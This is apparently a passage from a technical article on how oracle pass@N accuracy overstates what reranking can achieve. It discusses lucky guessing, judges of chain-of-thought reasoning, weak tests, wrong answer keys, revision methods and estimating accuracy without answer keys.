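Tests can play the same role for programs if they are thorough and available. Brown and colleagues raised the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt result from any system at the time. They used the benchmark's tests to identify successful attempts, but a programmer facing a newly reported bug rarely has such tests.

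### Guessing

Suppose a generator answers a four-option question at random. Each answer has a 75% chance of being wrong, so

pass@10 = 1 − 0.75^10 = 0.94

The oracle succeeds 94% of the time even though the generator guesses at random. A scorer that also chose at random would be right only 25% of the time. The table gives the oracle's accuracy under random guessing for other numbers of possible answers.

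| Possible answers | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in the last row. Lucky guesses hardly affect the oracle score on AIME with ten candidates, but they could account for most of it with 1,000.

Guessing common answers first works better than guessing blindly. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested a method that ignores the question and lists answers in order of how often they occur in the training set. For some language models, it solved more problems than repeated sampling did. On MATH and on Entity Questions, a set of factual questions, *Keep Guessing?* reports results as good as or better than sampling with far fewer attempts.

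Guessing can also produce a large selection gap. Suppose a generator always answers half the questions on a four-option test correctly and guesses the rest. Its single-sample accuracy is 62.5%, and the oracle reaches 97% with ten candidates. A scorer with no more information than the generator can't close any of that 35-point gap.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that gives less credit for luck. Cover@τ is the share of problems that the generator solves with a probability of at least τ. Pass@N is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

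pass@N = ∫₀¹ N(1 − τ)^(N − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

Every threshold has equal weight at N = 1, but at N = 100 more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%, so the oracle figure mostly measures whether the generator can ever produce the right answer. In the half-known test, Cover@0.5 is 50%, the share of questions the generator knows. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), which is about choosing between models, uses a main threshold of 10%, or at least two correct responses in its samples. But a threshold excludes sound solutions that the generator rarely finds, and a good reranker is most useful for those.

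Another approach is to look for signs of guessing within a solution. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks how likely the generator is to reach the right answer from each point in its reasoning. If that likelihood stays low and then jumps near the end, the answer may have been a guess. The solutions flagged this way suggested that luck had greatly inflated pass@N on AIME 2025.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

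A stricter oracle can require sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. If d of the n candidates have both, the subset formula becomes

CoT-Pass@N = 1 − C(n − d, N) / C(n, N)

CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@N to re-examine Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake RLVR-trained ones in large pools of answers. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR-trained version, using up to 1,024 answers per problem. On ordinary pass@N, the base model caught up as N grew. On CoT-Pass@N, the trained model stayed ahead at every N on AIME 2024 and 2025. The difference was less clear on MATH-500, where the base model solved most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva,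 the trained model showed no improvement.

These results depend on how well a language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested that judge and two larger ones on 720 solutions with correct answers. A program inserted errors into copies of each solution, so the researchers knew what was wrong with every copy. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning.

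| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed midway, answer still right | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer still right | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing the number had no measurable effect on any of the judges. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. Their verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. Some of the changed numbers may not have affected later steps, so a lenient judge could reasonably have treated them as slips.

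Requiring the judge's approval lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for older generators but only 4.1 points for newer ones. The judge approved 61.6% of the older generators' correct answers and 94.8% of the newer generators'. The newer generators may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. Taşaltı and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

An unreliable judge is even less useful for large pools, because the measure counts a problem as solved if the judge approves even one solution. Suppose a judge approves 10% of flawed solutions. If a pool contains 20 flawed solutions with the right answer, the judge will approve at least one of them 88% of the time.

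Stronger judges may do better. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, asked models to find the first mistake in logic solutions of seven to ten steps. GPT-4o found it 16% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 82.5%. But the solutions were short and artificial, and mistakes in long competition solutions may be much harder to find.

Human readers can also check the reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues had annotators look for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts in solutions with correct answers. They used 90 AIME problems, a 72-billion-parameter maths model as the generator and an ORM of the same size. The oracle was far ahead of best-of-N when only final answers counted. Its lead shrank when flawed solutions were excluded, because flaws were much more common among its correct answers than among those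 of best-of-N.

The same correction can change the share of the possible gain that the ORM recovers. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a single answer solves 40, the ORM 55 and the oracle 80, so the ORM recovers 38% of the possible gain. If checking the reasoning removes 3, 3 and 15 of these successes, the figures become 37, 52 and 65, and the ORM recovers 54%. The ORM's choices are the same in both cases, but its share rises because solutions that were right by luck no longer count towards the oracle's total.

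The annotators were strict, though, and counted a solution as flawed if it jumped to the answer without justification, even though a generator can use a sound method without writing it out. Wang, Yang and colleagues also did not test reasoning models that write long solutions, so their flaw rates may not apply to current generators.

### Weak tests and wrong answer keys

In programming, the oracle counts a task as solved if even one wrong program passes the tests. If the tests accepted a quarter of a generator's wrong programs on every task, at least one of ten wrong programs would pass 94% of the time, the same rate as for ten blind guesses among four options. The effect is smaller when the wrong programs that pass are concentrated on certain tasks, as Stroebl and colleagues found.

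When the same tests choose and grade the programs, wrong programs that pass go undetected. Stroebl and colleagues graded with larger test sets, which exposed more of these errors in weaker models' programs than in stronger models', so weak tests can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate their scores. The wrong programs that passed the original tests also broke instructions on naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did.

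Other grading errors make the oracle figure too low because overly specific tests or strict text matching reject correct answers. A length limit can lower the figure much more. Taşaltı and colleagues tested small reasoning models on AIME 2026 with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per solution, and most solutions hit the limit before reaching an answer. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7% on the same 30 problems.

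A wrong answer key can make the oracle score too low or too high. If every candidate in a small pool gives the truly correct answer, the oracle's choice is marked wrong. A larger pool may include a candidate that makes the same mistake as the key, and the oracle gets credit for choosing it. An ORM that chooses the truly correct answer is marked wrong in both cases, so the measured selection gap grows with N even though the ORM's choices are correct.

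### Revising instead of selecting

A method that writes new answers can exceed the oracle accuracy of the original pool. Tomihari and Ichikawa built one that uses the verifier's criticisms to guide further attempts:

1. A language model scores the candidates against a list of requirements and notes possible faults.
2. If no candidate scores well, or too many judgments are uncertain, the model repairs the best candidate and the runner-up, and writes a third solution using a new approach.
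3. A program removes duplicates and, for code, solutions that fail the public tests.
4. The model chooses between the original winner and the remaining new solutions.

The method started with five candidate programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. With Gemma 4 31B, all five candidates were wrong on 117 problems, and the method solved 18 of them. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 7 of 215 such problems.

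The method did not beat the original oracle overall, because it also returned wrong programs for problems where the pool contained a correct one:

| Generator | First candidate | Selection only | Revision and selection | Oracle, original pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.2% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

With Gemma, 18 newly solved problems offset 18 failures on problems the oracle could solve. With Qwen, there were 7 newly solved problems and 8 such failures. Three more ordinary samples would probably also have solved some of the remaining problems, so criticism of earlier attempts may not explain all the new successes. Across both models and eight test sets, revision beat selection in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three.

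Oracle accuracy is the highest accuracy that selection can reach from a particular pool of answers. If a system adds revised answers, the larger pool has its own oracle accuracy, and to reach it the system still has to pick a correct answer whenever the pool contains one.

### Ability or luck

A large selection gap may mean that the generator produced sound solutions and the scorer ranked them too low, in which case a better scorer would raise accuracy. It may also mean that the generator reached the right answers by luck, with nothing in the text to show they were right. A scorer could then pick them out only by solving the problem itself. Most gaps probably have both causes.

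One way to tell them apart is to improve the scorer while keeping the pool fixed. Chi and Wang trained a PRM on logical arguments containing a known first mistake. When it chose among eight answers from Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on seven logic test sets was 59.1%, compared with 52.8% when the untrained Llama chose. Better judging can therefore close at least 6.3 points of the gap. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. HANS, one of the seven sets, has only two possible labels, so eight random guesses would include the right one 99.6% of the time.

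A much stronger judge makes this test less informative, because it may work out the answer itself instead of using the candidates' reasoning. If it chooses the correct answer no more often than it produces one in a single attempt, the gain may have little to do with the reasoning in the pool.

Training provides another kind of evidence. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, collected questions that a model got wrong at temperature 0 but right in at least one of eight samples. These were four-option logic questions, on which eight blind guesses would succeed 90% of the time, so luck was a serious possibility. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the correct samples and tested its single-answer accuracy on new questions:

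| Training examples | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 55.4% |
| Questions the model already got right | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| Questions solved only by sampling | 62.6% | 70.7% |

All the training runs on a given test set used the same number of questions. In another run, Liu and colleagues used the answer key to pick failed questions, whether or not sampling had solved them. For about half of these questions, all eight samples were wrong. Accuracy after this run was 9.5 points lower on LogiQA and 6.9 points lower on ReClor than after training on questions that sampling had solved.

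The result suggests that many of the successes reflected partial ability. If sampling had succeeded purely by luck, the solved and unsolved questions would have been alike, and it should have mattered little which ones the model trained on. Wrong labels on the hardest questions could also explain some of the difference.

Successes that took more samples to find were less useful. Adding questions that the model first solved on samples five to eight made no clear difference to accuracy. These later successes may owe more to luck, but the added questions also replaced practice on questions the model already got right. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to that trade-off.

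A scorer may not be able to detect the ability that training brings out. The training answers in these runs were just option letters, with no reasoning to assess, so a scorer would have to solve the logic question to identify the correct letter.

### Estimating without an answer key

The selection gap has an upper limit that can be calculated without an answer key. If all the candidates for a problem give the same final answer, the reranker and the oracle are either both right or both wrong, so a gap can arise only where final answers differ. If they differ on 30% of problems, the gap is at most 30 percentage points.

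Experts can estimate reranked and oracle accuracy by grading answers to a random sample of problems. Reranked accuracy requires one check per problem, while oracle accuracy requires checking each distinct answer until one is correct. With 200 problems, the standard error of either estimate is at most about 3.5 percentage points. However, Dorner and colleagues showed that results from small pools of answers do not determine the results for large ones.

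A scorer with known error rates can also provide an estimate of single-sample accuracy. If it accepts a share T of correct answers and a share F of wrong ones, the share it accepts overall is a = Tp + F(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (a − F) / (T − F)

If a scorer with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 accepts 26% of new answers, the estimated single-sample accuracy is 20%. This estimate is reliable only if the scorer's error rates are the same on the new problems. If F had risen to 0.15, the scorer would accept 30% of answers, and the formula, still using F = 0.1, would give 25% instead of 20%.

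Estimating oracle accuracy from an ORM's scores is riskier, even if each score is a reliable probability. Suppose ten candidates each have a 10% chance of being correct. If their successes were independent, the chance that at least one is correct would be 65%. But if all ten give the same final answer, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that the pool contains a correct answer is only 10%.
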